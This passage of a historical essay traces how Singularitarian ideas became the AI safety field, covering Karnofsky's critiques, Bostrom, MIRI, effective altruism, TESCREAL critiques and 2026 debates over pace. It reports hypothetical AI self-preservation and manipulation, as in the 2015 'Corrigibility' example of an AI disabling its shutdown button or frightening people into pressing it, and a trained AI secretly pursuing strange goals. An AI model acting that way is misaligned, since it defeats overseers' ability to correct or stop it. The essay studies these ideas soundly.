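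AI researchers gave their first organised response in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up a panel on the field's long-term future. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. In their interim report that August, the panellists were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. They thought the public and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems, such as criminals using AI or programs that imitate people. Horvitz told the *New York Times* that some technologists' ideas resembled the Rapture.

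The panellists knew far more about existing AI than the Singularity Institute's staff did, so their scepticism was good evidence that nobody was about to build a superintelligence. It was weaker evidence about what would happen if somebody did, because they published their verdict without their reasoning. They didn't answer Good's argument, or Omohundro's about resources and survival. Some recommended research to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and to work out how likely it was. More of them supported developing better ways to check how complex systems will behave, which was nearly what the institute wanted.

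### Karnofsky and the donors

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had received several requests to assess the institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the institute offered donors a strong chance to do good. He planned to attend that year's Summit and said he might change his mind in either direction.

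A commenter asked Karnofsky how anyone who values total happiness could prefer even the best charity for people alive today to one that slightly reduced the risk of extinction, given the size of the future. Karnofsky replied that there was an "enormous gulf" between this argument and the conclusion that charities working on extinction risk were the best ones to support. It bothered him that the argument would sound equally good whatever the facts were and whoever was running the project. He thought projects that expect results within a few years were more likely to succeed because they can find out that they are wrong.

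He also feared a "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's 2007 name for a puzzle in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but if the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to make paying worthwhile.

Nick Beckstead, then a graduate student in philosophy, thought the comparison was unfair. In a close American state, one voter has about one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't call voting a mugging. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, even counting only people now alive. An effort with one chance in ten million of doing that would therefore save seven lives on average.

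Karnofsky answered that he did not object to acting on small probabilities. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, provided he trusted the figures. But he had no figure to trust for the Singularity Institute's chance of success, and could not comfortably say that it exceeded any particular number, however small. Beckstead replied that you can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it is at least one in a million. That argument can set a lower limit on the danger, but not on how much a donation reduces it. Another reader pointed out that a charity trying to prevent the end of life might cause it. The worry was not far-fetched, since the institute had set out in 2000 to build a superintelligence as fast as possible.

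In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", which made three objections to the institute's case. The first was that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would itself be extremely dangerous, because its designers could never rule out a mistake, and one might be enough. The second was that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI could work the same way, and that people could then use it to check whether anything more ambitious was safe. The third was that the institute's work would matter only if a long series of specific assumptions all held, an objection that restates Nordmann's complaint in terms of probability.

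He also had doubts about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and little to show for its years of work, and its staff seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. These doubts were directly relevant to a donor, who had to judge what this particular group would do with the money.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, accepted much of the criticism of how it had been run and described what it was changing. Yudkowsky defended its ideas, arguing that a route on a map is easy to check because people already know what makes a route good. If a superintelligent planner recommended a plan to cure cancer, nobody could follow all the plan's consequences, so the planner would need a way to identify the ones people cared about before it could choose a plan or explain it properly. The problem of giving the machine the right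 goal would therefore remain in another form.

Both men were partly right about what followed. The first widely used language models were tools in roughly Karnofsky's sense. They answered questions, left the user to act, and did not try to take over anything. Such tools may well be safer than agents, but customers wanted AI that would do the work for them, so companies soon turned the same models into agents that write and run programs on their own.

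Karnofsky had never denied the danger of advanced AI, but he later came to see it as a higher priority. In 2016, when he was running the foundation Open Philanthropy, he put the risks of advanced AI first among three important subjects on which his views had changed, and made them a major area for grants. He did not come to agree with the institute about how to deal with those risks. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 that year but said it had strong reservations about the institute's research.

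## From Singularitarianism to AI safety, 2009 to 2026

After Karnofsky changed his mind about AI, he began to fund people who called their subject "AI safety" or "AI alignment". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people actually want, roughly what Yudkowsky had called Friendliness. By then hardly anyone used the word "Singularitarian", and the Singularitarians themselves had done much to get rid of it.

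### LessWrong and a change of name

Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts from Overcoming Bias to LessWrong, a new site about how to think more accurately, where readers could write their own posts and vote on each other's. Until the end of April, the rules banned any mention of the Singularity or human-level AI so that the topic wouldn't take over. Regulars called themselves rationalists, and someone who came for an essay on probability could read for weeks before coming across superintelligence. Yudkowsky attracted more readers with a very long story in which Harry Potter investigates magic by experiment, published in instalments between 2010 and 2015.

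In 2011 the Singularity Institute worked out of four apartments in Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold its name, its web address and the Summit to Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, and the next month it became MIRI. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that people conflated three meanings of "Singularity". After the sale, MIRI no longer had to explain which one it meant.

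Bostrom avoided it too. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he complained of the word's "techno-utopian connotations" and wrote about an intelligence explosion instead.

### *Superintelligence*

The book begins with a fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant. One of them asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others answer that finding one will be hard enough, and fly off to look.

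The rest of the book is the careful statement of the argument that Goertzel had asked for in 2010. Most of the parts were old, but Bostrom fitted them together and defined his terms. In his formula for the speed of an intelligence explosion, for example, the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work itself, the effort grows in proportion to *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly, which is a mathematical version of Hanson's 1998 objection. The formula doesn't determine which will happen, but Bostrom thought a slow rise was less likely.

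This time people outside the movement paid attention. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, 80 times the largest donation the Singularity Institute received in 2007.

AI researchers also began to work on the problem. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents with learning systems. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Amodei and his co-authors argued that people could discuss such accidents without invoking superintelligence. Their approach was closer to Goertzel's method than to Yudkowsky's, because a laboratory can reproduce a small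 failure and try to fix it. By May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the money for this work came from effective altruists, who use evidence and arithmetic to decide how to do the most good with their incomes or careers. The movement took shape after the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009. The group's members pledged part of their income to charity, and most at first wanted to fight poverty and tropical disease.

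Beard and Torres describe how some members came to prioritize the distant future. If everyone's welfare counts equally, and most people who will ever live have not yet been born, the best way to help the most people may be to ensure that there is a future and that it goes well. Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about extinction and charity, defended this position, later known as longtermism, in his 2013 doctoral thesis. He distinguished targeted work, such as research on a particular danger, from broad work, such as improving education or political institutions.

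Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and how easily people can make progress on it. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a danger removes the same share of it. An extra dollar then does good in proportion to the size of the danger divided by the money already spent. If nuclear war is twice as dangerous as AI but receives 100 times as much money, an extra dollar does 50 times as much good when spent on AI safety. According to Beard and Torres, such reasoning led many longtermists to put AI first, even if they didn't consider it the most likely cause of a catastrophe. But the argument weakens as spending on AI safety grows, and it assumes that money can buy progress, which Karnofsky doubted in 2010.

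A minority objected that survival isn't enough. They wanted to prevent "s-risks", futures that contain far more suffering than all of history so far. A civilisation that spread across the galaxy would still be a calamity if most of its inhabitants were miserable. Such a future is hard to reject under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, because humanity would have survived and fulfilled its technological potential.

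By then MIRI was one organisation among many. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in 2012, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2018. Open Philanthropy, despite its earlier reservations, gave MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020.

Effective altruism's reputation suffered badly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Beckstead, who was running FTX's charitable fund, resigned with his whole team. Earlier that year Bankman-Fried had told an interviewer that he would repeatedly take a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. After ten such bets, the expected value is 22 per cent higher,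 but the chance that anything still exists is about one in 840. Most effective altruists would refuse the bet, and nothing in longtermism recommends stealing from customers. But taking the bet maximises expected value each time, so anyone who argues for preventing extinction on the grounds that it maximises expected value has to explain where that rule stops applying.

### Links to the AI companies

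Of the leading AI companies, DeepMind has the clearest link to the Singularitarians. Its co-founder Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel's start-up around 2000, and later suggested to him the phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for AI with the full range of human abilities. In 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, where they hoped to meet Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced them to him at a party in Thiel's house, and Thiel's investment fund became DeepMind's first large backer. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, also invested, having become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

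Fear of Google then helped create OpenAI. In an email to Musk in May 2015, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. In 2000, Yudkowsky had made nearly the same argument for building AI quickly, though he feared military nanotechnology rather than Google. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with others in December 2015. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues the next year. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. Karnofsky, who is married to Amodei's sister and co-founder Daniela, later joined the staff.

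In February 2023 Altman wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know, though he may also have been teasing a critic.

This history shows who met whom and who paid, but not what would have happened otherwise. Another investor might have backed DeepMind, and the methods behind language models came mostly from people outside the movement. In 2012 two of Geoffrey Hinton's students in Toronto worked with him on a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within months, Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding for the three men's company. In 2017 Google researchers designed the transformer, the basis of today's language models. Large companies would probably have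 spent heavily on neural networks even without the Singularitarian movement.

The movement more plausibly affected who led AI development and what they said they were trying to build. In 2007 few respectable researchers admitted to wanting a machine with general intelligence. DeepMind and OpenAI later announced it as their purpose and spoke publicly about its dangers. Even so, the people who led this work came to it by different routes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he started as a biologist, joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up cures for disease, and was working on its risks by 2016.

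### From building superintelligence to banning it

Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. His own institute had set out in 2000 to build a superintelligence. It had stopped trying to program one by about 2003, and then spent years on the mathematics of how a safe one might work.

One problem from that period shows why progress was slow. The makers of an AI with a shutdown button want it to neither resist a shutdown nor cause one. In a 2015 paper called "Corrigibility", Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried to write down a goal that would make an AI behave this way. If the AI expects 100 points from its normal work and none after a shutdown, it gains by disabling the button. If its makers award 150 points for a shutdown, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

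The obvious fix is to give the AI, when its shutdown button is pressed, exactly the points it would otherwise have earned, so that it has no reason to cause or prevent the press. But an AI that is indifferent to its button also has no reason to mend the wire when it breaks, or to put buttons on the machines it builds. "Corrigibility" (2015) described this problem but did not solve it.

MIRI began a new line of research in 2017, kept most of it secret, and announced at the end of 2020 that the research had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI turned from research to campaigning. That March, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down all large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 MIRI said its new priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

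Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to the general public in September 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, at least for a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Engineers grow a modern AI rather than writing it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its output scores well, and nobody understands how those numbers produce the output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which rewarded ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, an AI that behaves well in training might want something strange, and pursue it once it has better options.

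The comparison explains how training can miss its target, but it doesn't show that the miss will be large enough to kill everyone. Unlike evolution, engineers can inspect a system, notice a problem and train it again. Recent experiments have found that only some training in ethics carries over to new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there may be only one try with a superintelligence, because nobody would survive a serious mistake to correct it.

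Yudkowsky's proposed remedy also reverses his earlier position. In 2000 he made it a principle that Singularitarians should not suppress technologies, and he planned to evade any law that got in the way. He and Soares now want a treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more powerful AI methods. These measures amount to the relinquishment Joy proposed, including limits on the pursuit of knowledge.

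Relinquishment has become easier to enforce in one respect since the debate of 2000. Joy feared technologies that needed no rare materials, but the largest AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which very few factories can make and inspectors could count. Limiting chips would not be enough by itself, because better methods could reduce the number needed. If that number fell to a third every year, then after five years eight chips could do what takes nearly 2,000 today. The book therefore proposes stopping the research as well, though research is much harder to inspect than hardware.

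### Three waves of research

As the field grew, its members began to argue about its origins. Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk up to 2020 into three waves. They add that the waves are not separate groups of people and that later waves did not replace earlier ones.

| Wave | Began | What it values | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist | 2002, with Bostrom's paper | Humanity reaching its full, posthuman potential | Traces each danger from a cause to a catastrophe |
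| Effective altruist | About 2009 | The most good for everyone, including future people | Compares causes by expected value, with probabilities as degrees of belief |
| Systemic | About 2014 | No single ethical theory | Studies how shocks spread through societies and ecosystems |

Their main example of the systemic wave is a 2014 paper by the risk researcher Seth Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh. Baum and Handoh asked how much change humanity can absorb before it crosses a threshold from which it can't return. On this approach, a danger includes more than its trigger. If an AI learns to break into computers, the harm also depends on how well engineers have secured the power grid and how many people would be helpless without it. Governments could reduce the harm by securing the grid, even if they never agreed about superintelligence.

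This works well for damage that comes in degrees, but less well against the kind of AI Yudkowsky describes, which would look for any remaining weakness.

Beard and Torres think the transhumanist wave limited its own audience, because most people don't want to become posthuman or to create as many happy beings as possible, and will find a field with those aims absurd. They add that this doesn't necessarily undermine the truth of its claims. They say much the same about effective altruism, and suspect that some researchers kept quiet about their criticisms for fear of losing grants.

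### The TESCREAL bundle

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, has since made a much harsher case with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led AI ethics research at Google. They coined "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism is the hope that humanity's descendants will spread new kinds of minds through space. Their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* with the question of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

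Gebru and Torres answer that the seven movements share members and ideas, and that their values descend from Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, remain common among those who want to build AGI. In their view, this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". They want researchers to build testable systems for defined tasks and to give up on a machine that is supposed to do everything.

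The link to eugenics has some historical basis. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The older eugenicists wanted to control who had children, while their successors looked to genetic technology. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, though he thought genetic engineering would make this unimportant. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. When the email resurfaced in January 2023, he apologised and repudiated it.

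None of this bears on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the idea of correlation, which statisticians still use because it works. The argument that a machine with almost any goal will seek resources contains no premise about heredity or race, and people can check it whatever they think of Bostrom.

The origins do matter where ideas depend on values, as Bostrom's definition of existential risk does. Readers who don't share his transhumanism have reason to examine such definitions closely and to ask whose views were missing when a small group chose them.

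The claim of shared membership is true of the leaders but doubtful for everyone else. Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to several of the movements, and Goertzel wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. But Hughes's survey of his institute's readers had already found many transhumanists who didn't support Singularitarianism, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Hughes, who had once called the Singularitarians messianic, joined Eli Sennesh in dismissing TESCREAL as a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. Torres was more careful in the history written with Beard, which describes effective altruism as having no prior commitment to transhumanism.

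The bundle explains only part of why companies want AGI. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that it omits other strands in the history of AI. The researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 hoped to reproduce every feature of intelligence in a machine, long before the Extropians. Gebru and Torres can reply that most of the field had dropped this ambition by the 1990s, and that people like Goertzel and Legg helped to revive it. Companies also have a simpler motive, since a machine that could do anyone's job would be worth a fortune.

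### What the label gets right

Ozy Brennan replied to Torres with *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that outsiders may find the label useful. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is to blame for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to each other in the eyes of a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Andreessen's position is also close to the case for haste that Yudkowsky made in 2000.

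Brennan objects that Torres infers a shared ideology from shared assumptions, and treats strange thought experiments as if they were plans. Rationalists and effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning to stop following an argument once its conclusions become monstrous. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for when to stop, which won't reassure anyone who fears that another Bankman-Fried will follow such an argument too far.

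Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes that AI may cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Brennan writes that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". This is mostly right about the present dispute. As Beckstead had pointed out to Karnofsky, even a small cut in the risk of extinction would, on average, save many people now alive, so people can care about it without counting the trillions not yet born. But philosophy does matter when people ask how long to wait for a safer AI, because the answer depends on whether they count future lives.

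Brennan also questions Torres's alternative. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and for an end to economic growth. Brennan points out that only about half of children used to reach 15, and asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. Torres condemns Yudkowsky for risking nuclear war to enforce a treaty on AI, but also supports a moratorium on AI research. Brennan can't see how anyone would enforce a moratorium without threatening force. Bostrom ran into the same difficulty with nanotechnology in 2002, and no advocate of a ban has solved it.

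### Becker on space and growth

The science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, attacked a wider group in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. His targets include Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the longtermists, as well as Musk and Jeff Bezos, who want to settle space. He argues that the futures these people envision are scientifically implausible, and that belief in them gives billionaires an excuse to gather power and neglect problems on Earth.

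Becker's strongest arguments are about physics. Mars has poisonous soil, almost no air and dangerous radiation, so a colony there would be a poor refuge from any disaster on Earth. He also argues that growth can't go on forever, even in space, and arithmetic supports him. If energy use grows by 3 per cent a year, people will need the Sun's entire output in about 1,000 years and the whole galaxy's about 800 years after that. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect the energy in time.

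This rules out endless exponential growth, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's estimate of future lives, which assumes a fixed number of stars and billions of years to use them. The danger from AI also doesn't depend on anyone leaving the Earth. Becker regarded superintelligence as another fantasy, a judgement that now looks mistaken. In November 2026 an AI produced a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, says the solution sent the mathematical world into disarray.

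Yudkowsky's 2001 example also used the Riemann hypothesis. In it, a sceptic expected an AI to turn the Solar System into a computer to solve the problem. The real machine didn't do that. So AI can now do a task that people once associated with superintelligence without having the single-minded goal that was supposed to make it deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the danger begins when a machine can outwit everyone at everything, and no machine can do that yet.

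### The argument over pace in 2026

People who run AI companies now talk about superintelligence in terms that would have got them laughed at in 2007, but they still try to distance themselves from the people who talked about it first. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned in January against "doomerism", meaning treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Outsiders used to accuse anyone who feared AI of religious thinking, but now people who were worried about AI themselves made this criticism of others who shared the worry.

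By September, Amodei (2026) was himself arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His second essay, in November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models.

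Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait would lengthen a six-month generation of models by only about 8 per cent, but it would triple the length of each round if a model could ever design its successor in a week. The rule therefore has little effect now and would matter most in the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, provided the company still followed it when the temptation to break it was strongest.

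Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first two reasons resemble the case for haste made in 2000, although he denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He hopes a successful, careful company will push its rivals to copy its precautions, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

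Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky most deeply about what determines the risk. He says that builders can make the danger very small through their choices, and he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Yudkowsky still thinks, as he did when he changed his mind, that even the most careful company can fail. Careful choices will help only if somebody finds a method that works, and a slower pace gives more time to find one.

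In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political writer Dave Karpf (2026) accepted much of the diagnosis, agreeing that a commercial race is likely to lead to bad outcomes. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the leading companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each increase. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures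 improve "and as human capabilities grow".

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, described a limit that can rise as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too quick, because a limit that rises only after a company has demonstrated its safeguards could hold for years. Whether it does depends on who decides if the demonstration was good enough. If the companies do the judging, Vinge's old worry applies again, since each will lose ground to any rival that judges itself more leniently.

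Some politicians denied that there was anything to limit. On 14 September Donald Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said it was a hoax that AI would take over and destroy the world. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared this hoax to warnings about climate change. But ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he also described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. His government still took some precautions. By the end of the month, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had signed an accord with AI companies that encouraged them to let in outside evaluators.
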